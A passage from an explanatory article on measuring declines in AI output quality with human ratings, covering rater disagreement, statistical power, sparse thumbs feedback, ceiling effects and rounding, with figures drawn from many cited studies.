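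Random mistakes make a decline look smaller. If each vote is right 83% of the time, a true win rate of 42% appears as about 45%. Collecting votes on more pairs makes the 45% estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 42%. Taking the majority of three votes on each pair would bring it to about 43%. With enough pairs, the decline still shows up as a win rate below 50%.

A team that only wants to track a system's average score doesn't need a reliable score for each output. It can usually learn more by rating more outputs than by collecting more ratings of each one. With a single-rater reliability of 0.37, one rating for each of 300 outputs gives an average with a standard error 24% smaller than three ratings for each of 100. This calculation leaves out differences in severity between raters.

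### What averaging can't fix

People may agree very little when outputs are closely matched. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a model trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, and one from a related model without that training, such as GPT-4o. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, including empathy and engagement.

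Averaged over all six questions, two readers chose the same story 53.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Alpha was 0.07. Reliability was 0.08 for one reader's judgment and 0.33 for the average of all seven. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 46 readers per pair, compared with seven for the speaking test. In an earlier study, readers rated a more varied set of stories, some by much weaker models, on the same five qualities. The average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60 in that study, compared with about 0.27 here.

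All seven readers agreed on the better story in three pairs. The paper treats the difference in quality as clear in these pairs, and some comments point to specific faults, such as a story that "takes too long to reach the prompt". But if the readers had chosen at random, they would still all agree on about one pair in 64. A set of 60 pairs would then have about one unanimous pair on average, and three or more about 7% of the time. The researchers also had no separate measure of how much the stories in each pair differed.

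According to the paper, much of the disagreement arose because readers valued different things. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another chose it in 37%, a gap too wide to be due to chance. Some readers' overall choices depended more on engagement and authenticity, while others took most of the qualities into account.

The paper also points out that six of the seven readers were internally consistent. Their overall choices matched their choices on at least one quality fairly well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83 for each reader. Readers who answered every question at random wouldn't show this consistency, but readers who quickly picked a favorite story and chose it on all six questions could. The persistent differences between readers are stronger evidence that their tastes differ.

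Differences in taste can hide a decline completely. Suppose an update makes a model's stories more moving but harder to follow. If half the readers care mainly about emotion and half about clarity, the new version wins about 50% of comparisons, however many people vote. That win rate is accurate for the group as a whole, but half the readers now get stories they like less.

Shared mistakes are harder to notice because they look like agreement. In the Spearman-Brown formula, anything raters have in common counts as quality. If all raters like long answers, their scores rise and fall together, and the calculated reliability goes up even if the long answers are worse. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who missed errors in confident text could have had high calculated reliability.

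The automatic judges in the story study were far more one-sided than the readers. A combination of five language-model judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while 55.2% of the readers' votes went to that model. For DeepSeek's models, the judges favoured the reasoning model in 95% of pairs and the readers in 43%. All five judges leaned the same way, but three used the same underlying model, so they were not independent. The readers were too divided to establish which stories were better, and the judges' agreement does not establish it either, because judges with a common bias would be nearly unanimous whether or not they were right.

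People can share a bias too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If publicity gives most users the same high expectations, their ratings could agree closely and stay high even after the models get worse.

### When scores and preferences conflict

The result can also depend on whether raters score answers separately or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), 13 crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers converted the scores to preferences by treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons in 59% of the 500 pairs.

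Most of these conflicts involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the methods chose opposite winners in only 14%. Some conflict was inevitable because different people used each method. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people making direct comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and direct comparisons agree 63% of the time. The change of method may therefore have added little to the ordinary disagreement between people. It probably added some, because each method's result combined the judgments of three people, which should have raised agreement.

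In a second experiment, more relevant to detecting a decline, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's preferences and another on its scores. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, then had people judge the chosen answers against those of a fixed reference model. In direct comparisons, the preference-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained version 39.2%. When people scored the answers separately, the score-trained version was slightly ahead, by 0.7 points. A company that replaced the preference-trained version with the score-trained one would see its win rate fall by about 6 points in direct comparisons, but would see no drop if people scored the answers separately.

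This effect could be due to chance, because with 553 prompts the contrast between the two methods has a margin of error of up to about 8 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people value different qualities when scoring and when comparing, but this explanation is also unsettled. In their summary of the results, they write that scorers preferred denser answers, but in an example they discuss in detail, scorers penalised a dense answer and the people making comparisons preferred it.

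### Noise or differing values?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise try to reduce it through clearer instructions, discussion or majority votes. *Learning to summarize* gives some support for this approach, since its researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Many of their original disagreements may have come from details that one person had missed, although people can also persuade each other of something false. Removing the labelers with lower agreement rates did not help.

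Others argue that disagreement contains information. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, describe some of it as "genuine diversity in professional judgment". They trained a language model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The model gave the same score as the expert between 22% and 46% of the time. With another method of adapting the model, adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have had standards they couldn't fully put into words, but a model would also struggle to imitate someone who scored erratically.

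Researchers can separate these explanations by having people rate some outputs twice without telling them. A rater who gives the same ratings both times but disagrees with other people probably has a different standard. If the rater's own ratings change, the disagreement is more likely to be noise.

Disagreement may also show which outputs are hard to judge. Subasic and colleagues compared an automatic judge's scores, from 1 to 5, with those of five annotators. The judge matched the annotators' most common score 63% of the time when all five agreed on it, but 34% of the time when only two did.

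If raters disagree because they value different things, a team needs to look at individual raters as well as the average. In the example of the more moving but less clear stories, the overall win rate is 50%, the same as if no reader could tell the versions apart. Separate win rates for each reader would show that half of them usually prefer the new version and the other half usually prefer the old one.

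## How many ratings does it take to see a small decline?

Even if raters notice a decline, a small one is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a decline half as large takes about four times as many ratings.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A study detects a difference when its result is statistically significant, usually at the 5% level. At that level, two equally good versions would produce a significant result by chance only 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study can detect with that power.

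For pairwise preferences, the calculation is short. With n independent comparisons and a true win rate near 50%, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. The result is significant if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, about half of all studies would miss it, because observed rates fall on both sides of the true one. For 80% of studies to detect it, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. If d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, then

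$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

(The second 1.96 is 2.8 squared divided by 4, and it matches the first only by coincidence.) Detecting a win rate of 45% therefore takes about 800 comparisons, 48% takes 4,900 and 49% takes 19,600. With the 1,600 comparisons mentioned earlier, a test would detect Meta's win rate of 52.5% only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,100.

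The same formula gives the smallest effect a finished study could reliably detect, d = 1.4/√n. Cohere's annotators compared 150 pairs of answers for each language and set of prompts, so each group of 150 could reliably detect only a win rate of about 39% or lower. Pooled, all 1,500 comparisons of the 4-bit model could detect a win rate of about 46.4% or lower.

Random mistakes by raters increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a decline. If raters are right 83% of the time, a true win rate of 42% appears as 44.7%, so detecting it takes about 700 comparisons instead of 300.

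*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for 90% power, n ≈ 2.63/d², and applies it to votes on Arena. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. The median pair was 32 points from an even split, which takes 26 votes to detect. Six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and the median pair among those six needs about 500 votes. These figures don't support Lee's claim that most comparisons have small margins.

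However, these were mostly pairs of quite different models. A model and a slightly worse version of itself are likely to be much closer. Meta's early versions, for example, beat their predecessors by only 0.2 to 2.5 points.

### Few users press the button

Thumbs ratings in an A/B test need a slightly different formula, because both approval rates are uncertain. If approval is p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new one, each version needs

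$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rated responses. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation. A fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,750 rated responses per version. If users rate one response in a hundred, the company has to serve nearly 1.5 million responses from each version to collect them.

It is realistic to expect users to rate about one in a hundred outputs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a programming assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues think the developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work. Users of an AI research tool rated less than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research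 Tools* (2026). In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users voted on 690 of 27,587 AI-written comments on research papers, or 2.5%.

The table applies these rates to a service that starts at 90% approval. All figures are per version, and the last two columns show how many responses the company has to serve.

| Approval falls to | Rated responses | Served if users rate 2.5% | Served if users rate 0.6% |
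|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 8,000 | 33,000 |
| 85% | 680 | 27,000 | 114,000 |
| 88% | 3,800 | 154,000 | 640,000 |
| 89% | 14,750 | 590,000 | 2,460,000 |

A popular chatbot can quickly collect even the largest number of ratings listed here, but a company's internal tool may never collect that many. A fault that spoils only 1% of responses lowers approval by at most about one percentage point, so it belongs in the bottom row.

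A team that monitors quality by running a test at the 5% level every week will get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. It can avoid most of them by requiring stronger evidence each week, but keeping the chance of any false alarm over the year to about 5% takes more than twice as many ratings per test.

### Published studies are small

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, surveyed papers from a 2019 conference on language technology. They found 41 papers that compared systems using human ratings, with 117 comparisons in total. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was most common.

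Card and colleagues simulated human rating studies, using several large datasets to estimate how much outputs and raters vary. With 3 raters and 100 items, a study usually had less than an 80% chance of detecting a true difference smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.2 on that scale equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which most teams would notice without a study.

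Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. In an example from the same paper, 65% of people prefer system B, but a study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of detecting this. The result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) choose B, so every study that correctly finds B better overstates its lead. Cohere's borderline result for Japanese may be inflated in the same way.

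Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about summaries of news articles in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. When two systems' scores differed by 1 to 2 points on an automatic measure of word overlap, a study of 500 summaries had about a 50% chance of detecting a difference between them, and a study of 100 had about a 20% chance. This was even though the raters only had to check whether a summary contained particular facts, and agreed well with each other.

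Those studies covered older systems, but recent practice isn't much better. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long-form text. The median sample size was 170, and the median number of annotators was three. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. If a sample of 170 consists of pairwise comparisons, the study can reliably detect a decline only when the worse model wins about 39% of them or fewer.

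Automatic benchmarks have an advantage here because it is easy to add more questions. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), tests that compare two models question by question can detect a 0.3% fall in accuracy.

### More outputs or more raters?

A team with money for 1,000 ratings can spread them over many outputs or concentrate them on a few, and can hire many raters or a few. These choices affect different sources of error. If the work is shared evenly, the squared standard error of an average score is roughly

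$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{M}$$

for N outputs, R raters and M ratings in total. The three variances measure how much outputs differ in quality, how much raters differ in severity, and how much single ratings vary for other reasons.

If five raters rate all the outputs, and raters' averages have a standard deviation of half a point, differences between raters alone give the overall average a standard error of 0.22 points, even if they rate a million outputs. This error mostly cancels if the same people judge both versions. But some of them may like the new version more than others do, and only adding more raters can average that out.

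Rating the same outputs again also improves precision only up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with an example benchmark in which a model answers each question several times. Using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of extra answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance, and adding more questions would keep reducing it.

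Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more items or to rate each item more times. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated small studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. Rankings of translation systems were more repeatable with one rating per item than with two ratings each on half as many items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more repeatable results than fewer ratings per item on more items.

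The two studies probably conflict because they had different goals. Riley and colleagues compared average scores. The 2024 paper on ratings per item belongs to research on how closely a model's responses match those of a pool of people, which requires an accurate picture of how people respond to each item. A team watching for a fall in average satisfaction has a goal closer to that of Riley and colleagues, who caution that the best choice may be different for other tasks.

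### Repeated ratings by the same person

The sample sizes above assume independent ratings, but ratings by the same person tend to be alike. If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand ratings are worth about 345.

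In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a dataset in which the same people rated batches of 20 social media comments. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched the human ratings and one with some of its ratings randomly changed. When they ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed to be enough to distinguish the two on seven of eight metrics. When they kept each batch together, four of those metrics needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. These figures are approximate because they tested only a few sample sizes, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

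Related questions cause the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Lee found almost no such effect on Arena, but that check covered repeated prompts, which are rare there, and not repeated voters.

### "No significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Suppose a company compares a cheaper version of its model with the original on 100 prompts. The cheaper version wins 46%, and the company reports no significant difference. But the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56%, so the result is compatible with a serious decline. Lee thinks inconclusive results like this often mean the study was too small.

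Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two versions are about equally good. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a decline larger than the margin and one to rule out an improvement larger than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, and only then.

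Equivalence is expensive to show. If two versions really are equal, an 80% chance of showing that the win rate is within m of 50% takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2}{4m^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{m^2}$$

comparisons. A margin of 2 points takes about 5,400 comparisons, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. A team that only wants to rule out a decline can skip the test for an improvement, which reduces the 5,400 to about 3,900.

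Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none of which had a margin stated in advance. The claims were about benchmark accuracy, but the same problem applies to ratings. The required sample sizes in Singh's tables are too small, because the formula behind them uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28. This gives two equal models only a 60% chance of passing both tests.

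*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* uses an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. A 4-bit version of a small Qwen model passed on 220 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 0.11 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.05 points would take about 1,100 prompts. The study also compared two sets of answers from the unmodified model, much like the A/A tests that Kohavi and colleagues recommend, and found a difference of −0.05, consistent with zero. But the rater was a language model, so these results don't show whether people would notice a decline.

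The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems for adjusting sound, using ratings on a 5-point scale and a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems passed as equivalent even though the interval excluded zero. They would have failed with a margin of 0.2. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, based on how large a decline would matter to users.

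### What more ratings can't fix

More ratings don't remove a bias that raters share. Liu and colleagues found that when people rated summaries without a reference to check them against, their scores mostly followed general preferences unrelated to the article. Those preferences favoured longer summaries.

Suppose an update makes answers longer and less accurate, and raters choose the new version 52% of the time because they like longer answers. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the team can't tell which version raters prefer. With 10,000, it runs from 51% to 53%, and the team wrongly concludes that the update is an improvement.

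Feedback buttons add another bias, because the people who press them aren't a random sample of users. Suppose 90% of responses satisfy users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both rate 1% of the time, so measured approval is 90%. Then satisfaction falls to 89%, but some dissatisfied users stop rating, so as a group they now rate only 0.9% of the time. Measured approval is still 90.0%, and collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal the decline.

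Real data can be just as ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude, with a sample of 42,857 rated interactions per month. The share of thumbs up fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, even if repeated ratings by the same users made the true standard error two or three times as large. But it could mean that answers got worse, that different people were rating them, or that users were bringing harder tasks. The paper warns that people who give feedback are self-selected but considers trends over time informative, which is reasonable only if the mix of people and tasks stays about the same.

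## What happens when most outputs already score near the top of the scale?

When almost every answer from a chatbot gets 5 out of 5, slightly worse answers will mostly still get a 5. This ceiling effect makes a decline harder to detect, and in some cases it lets a worse system score higher than a better one.

### How a ceiling hides a decline

A simple model shows how much information a ceiling removes. Suppose perceived quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across answers, and raters give a 5 to every answer above a fixed threshold. If the average answer is m standard deviations above the threshold, the share of 5s is Φ(m), the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below m.

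The table shows the effect of a fall in quality of 0.3 standard deviations. The last column, calculated with the earlier formula for approval rates, gives the number of ratings each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| Average answer before the fall | 5s before | 5s after | Ratings per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 38% | 270 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 93% | 88% | 550 |
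| 2.5 standard deviations above | 99.4% | 98.6% | 2,600 |

Detecting the same decline in quality takes roughly ten times as many ratings at 99.4% as at 50%. If raters could report exactly how good each answer seemed, about 175 ratings per version would be enough in every case.

The same decline in quality also lowers the average score less when most answers already score 5. If the thresholds for the lower scores are one standard deviation apart, the average falls from 4.32 to 4.09 when half the answers scored 5 before the decline, but only from 4.93 to 4.87 when 93% did. In the second case, a dashboard that shows one decimal place would display 4.9 before and after the decline.

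A one-point fall in approval is easier to detect near the top of the scale because ratings vary less there. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 ratings per version, compared with 39,000 for a fall from 50% to 49%. But near the top, quality has to fall much further to lower approval by one point. In this model, approval drops from 50% to 49% when quality falls by 0.025 standard deviations, but a drop from 99% to 98% requires a fall of 0.27 standard deviations.

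### How rounding can reverse a preference

Ceilings are a special case of a more general problem, that raters have to round. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved that averaging rounded scores can reverse a rater's true preference. They assume that a rater has an exact value in mind for each text and rounds it up to the next whole number. The average rating is then the average value plus the average amount added by rounding.

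Suppose system X always produces texts worth 3.9, and system Y produces texts worth 3.1 or 4.1 equally often. X is better on average, 3.9 to 3.6. But rounding up to the next whole number adds 0.1 to each of X's scores and 0.9 to each of Y's, so X averages 4.0 and Y averages 4.5.

Rounding to the nearest whole number can have the same effect. If X is always worth 3.4 and Y is equally likely to be worth 2.6 or 3.6, X is better by 0.3 points on average, but after rounding X averages 3.0 and Y averages 3.5.

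Rounding can reverse which of two systems has the higher average only if their true averages are less than a point apart, as is usually the case for different versions of the same model. It must also raise one system's average more than the other's. If both systems' outputs are spread smoothly over several points of the scale, rounding up adds about half a point to each average, so the difference between them barely changes.

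When most outputs are in the top category, rounding errors may not cancel out. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are worth 5.0 and the rest are worth 3.9, for an average of 4.89. An update then improves the weak answers but makes the others blander, so every answer is worth 4.1. If raters round up to the next whole number, the average rating rises from 4.9 to 5.0, even though the average value has dropped by almost 0.8 points.

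### A test with GPT-3

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. From smallest to largest, these were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ninety crowdworkers each read 25 short stories, five for each of five prompts. Each model wrote one story per prompt, and a person wrote the fifth. The crowdworkers didn't know which stories were written by people.

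The crowdworkers then estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another, and rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, human writers to beat Ada, and human writers and Davinci to tie.

| Comparison | Expected | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in 1–5 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
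| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 69% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 58% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42% | −0.82 |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

They counted results as significant at the 10% level, and by that standard the estimated chances matched all five expectations and the ratings matched only two. The gap is smaller at the usual 5% level, where the estimates match four expectations and the ratings match three. The two results that change are the estimated chance for Ada against people and the rating difference between people and Davinci, which are significant only at the 10% level. The ratings also put all four models in the expected order, although two of the differences between adjacent models were too small to be significant.

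The comparison also favoured the estimates, because the crowdworkers based them on five stories by each writer and each rating on only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the ratings didn't fail for lack of data, since their tests had almost 100% power to detect differences of the observed size. That can't be right for the two steps that weren't significant, because tests with that much power would almost always have found differences of that size significant.

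The expectations are debatable. Larger models usually write better, but the Davinci model was also a later version than the other three, so size wasn't the only difference. The researchers cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, which may have removed some endings, and readers could reasonably prefer a complete story by Davinci to a truncated one by a person. The expectation of a tie came from earlier research in which people couldn't tell which texts Davinci had written, but people can like one text more than another without knowing who wrote either.

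The experiment therefore shows that the method of asking affects the result, but not that rounding is the reason. To show that, the researchers would need to collect both exact values and rounded scores for the same stories.

### Treating ranks as measurements

Satisfaction ratings are ordinal, meaning that only their order is certain. The step from 3 to 4 needn't represent the same difference in quality as the step from 4 to 5. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as ordinary numbers.

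Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversals. Averaging the answers to several ordinal questions doesn't solve the problem. They recommend an ordered-probit model, which has the same structure as the ceiling model above. It assumes that perceived quality follows a bell-shaped distribution and that thresholds divide this distribution into scores. It then estimates the average and spread that best fit how often each score occurs. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting such models.

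Estimating the spread is useful because an update can change a system's consistency as well as its average quality. Suppose the scale's thresholds are one unit apart. The old version's answers average 1.5 units above the threshold for a 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The new version's answers average 0.8 units above it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average rating would rise from 4.78 to 4.95, even though average quality fell. An ordered-probit model could detect the fall because it would use the whole distribution of scores.

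No statistical model can recover distinctions raters didn't record. If 99.4% of ratings are 5s, a model's estimate of quality depends on the other 0.6% and on the assumption that the distribution of quality is bell-shaped above the threshold for a 5, where the ratings provide no evidence of its shape.

### Lessons from patient surveys

Patients usually give high ratings, so hospitals have long dealt with ceiling effects. *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey* reports that individual questions on the survey received the top score 55% to 84% of the time. In *Patient-Centered Fertility Care in Kazakhstan*, almost four in five patients gave their care the highest score. The paper warns that such ratings can't easily distinguish meaningfully different experiences.

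A rating can be very reliable even when many people give the top score. In *The validation of the visual analogue scale for patient satisfaction*, patients who had had a hip replacement marked their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers at home and at the clinic agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.95, but 42% chose exactly 100.

Researchers often accept a questionnaire if no more than 15% of people get the maximum score, but this rule can be too lenient. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* examined a questionnaire on satisfaction with blood-thinning treatment. Only 10% of patients had the maximum total score, but 43% were so close to it that the questionnaire couldn't have detected an improvement in any one of them.

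Health researchers mostly worry about failing to detect improvements. The scale has more room to show a decline, since a patient who answered 10 can answer 8 next time. But a patient whose satisfaction falls from far above the threshold for a 10 to just above it will still answer 10.

### When ratings rise on their own

Ratings can also bunch near the top of a scale over time because raters become more generous. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire and rate freelancers. Between 2007 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

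Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved, so the researchers compared the stars with the written reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. More than half of the rise in ratings was inflation, meaning it exceeded what the text predicted. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

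The marketplace also began asking employers for private feedback, which it didn't show to freelancers or other employers. Over about nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave more than four stars in public. This is fairly direct evidence that public ratings can rise while satisfaction falls.

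Filippas and colleagues think employers don't want to harm a freelancer's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a mediocre one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give it. When the marketplace started publishing averages of the private scores, those scores began to rise too, although freelancers couldn't tell which employer had given which score.

This explanation doesn't apply well to AI. Few users worry that a low rating will harm a chatbot, and the researchers expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, as with products on Amazon. Their method is more useful here than their result, because a company could use it to check whether a stable thumbs-up rate still means the same thing. It would compare the rate with users' comments or with answers to a more specific question.

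### The ceiling depends on the question

AI systems don't always score near the top. In the Claude data described earlier, about a quarter of thumbs ratings were negative. Scores also depend on what people ask the system to do and what raters are asked to judge.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 difficult business questions written by 47 professionals. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should include. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and clarity, and marked which checklist items each answer included.

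| Answers from | Average score (1–5) | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 37.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| Human experts (33 questions) | 4.33 | 94.9% |

There was no serious ceiling effect among the models. Their average scores spanned more than a point, and all the differences between neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically significant. But Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 4.14 out of 5 while meeting only 62% of the checklist, so a score that looks close to the top can leave a lot of room for improvement.

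The scores may also be less sensitive near the top. From Mistral Large to Fable 5, the share of checklist items met rose by 24 percentage points and the average score rose by 1.1 points. From Fable 5 to the human experts, the share rose by 33 percentage points, but the score rose by only 0.19 points. The human answers covered fewer questions, but that doesn't explain the small increase in score, because Fable 5 averaged 4.15 on nearly the same set. If raters rarely give full marks, the practical ceiling may be closer to 4.3 than to 5.

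However, the checklist exaggerates the gap between models and people. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the checklists, so they knew what to include. They had rewritten their questions and checklists until a language model's answers met no more than 60% of the items on average. Still, evaluators who didn't know who wrote each answer ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time. This suggests a real difference that the scores from 1 to 5 mostly didn't reflect.

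### Harder prompts

Harder prompts can reduce the ceiling effect by moving the average answer closer to the quality level below which raters stop giving top scores. Translation researchers have tried this because recent systems make few errors on standard tests. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) examined human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of translations from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. The best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100.

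More recent tests seem to be harder. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, had annotators check one system's translations of two editions of the test and found major errors in 15.8% of passages from WMT24 and 24.0% from WMT26. The error rate rose in seven of nine languages but fell in Italian and Korean. Different people annotated the two tests, so some of the increase may come from stricter annotators.

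An increase of this size would help only a little. If we treat passages without a major error as the 5s in the ceiling model, detecting a fall of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 305 passages per version on the harder test and 360 on the easier one. Harder prompts reduce the number of passages needed much more when nearly every output gets the top score.

It isn't easy to find hard prompts automatically. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, language models asked how difficult a text would be to translate did little better than random selection at finding difficult ones. A model trained to predict translation quality from the original text did much better, but it favoured long texts. There were also signs that the selected texts might be unusually hard for some systems and unusually easy for others, which could bias a comparison between them.

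A team tracking quality over time also has to keep the difficulty of its prompts constant. If it uses only hard prompts, it could miss a fault that affects simple requests, which may be most of what users ask.

### Finer scales

Giving raters more points to choose from seems an obvious remedy. Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Designing questionnaires* with 2,400 patients at a Swiss hospital. The patients answered the same five questions on a short scale with three or four labelled answers, and on a scale from 0 to 10 with labels only at the ends.

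| Question about | Answers on short scale | Chose the best answer, short scale | Chose 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to return | 4 | 73% | 67% |
| Quality of treatment | 4 | 57% | 52% |
| Doctors' explanations | 3 | 77% | 54% |
| Nurses' explanations | 3 | 80% | 48% |
| Respect and dignity | 3 | 90% | 69% |

Dell-Kuster and colleagues conclude that the longer scale didn't substantially reduce the ceiling effect. That is true compared with a four-answer scale, but the reduction was large compared with a three-answer scale. This suggests that a two-option thumbs up or down loses a lot of information, and that going from 5 points to 10 may gain little. The comparison is imperfect because the short scale listed the best answers first and the long scale listed the worst first.

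Even a very fine scale can have a ceiling, as it did for the hip patients who scored exactly 100. Labels may matter more than the number of points. Dell-Kuster and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a 5-point scale with every point labelled had a much smaller ceiling effect than a 10-point scale labelled only at the ends. They recommend asking about concrete situations instead of asking general questions. For a chatbot, "Did you have to correct anything in this answer?" might work better than "How satisfied are you?"

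Combining several questions also leaves fewer people at the maximum. On the Press Ganey survey, only 29% of patients had a perfect total over all 24 questions. But ceilings on the individual questions can still distort the total, as Liddell and Kruschke found. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because a rater who would give both answers a 5 can still say which is better.

### Counting low scores

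Another remedy is to count bad ratings instead of averaging all of them. Whether this helps depends on how quality falls. The table shows roughly how many ratings per version are needed to detect each of two declines, starting from the case in which 93% of answers get a 5. In one, every answer gets slightly worse, by 0.3 standard deviations. In the other, a fault ruins 1% of answers, which all get a 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

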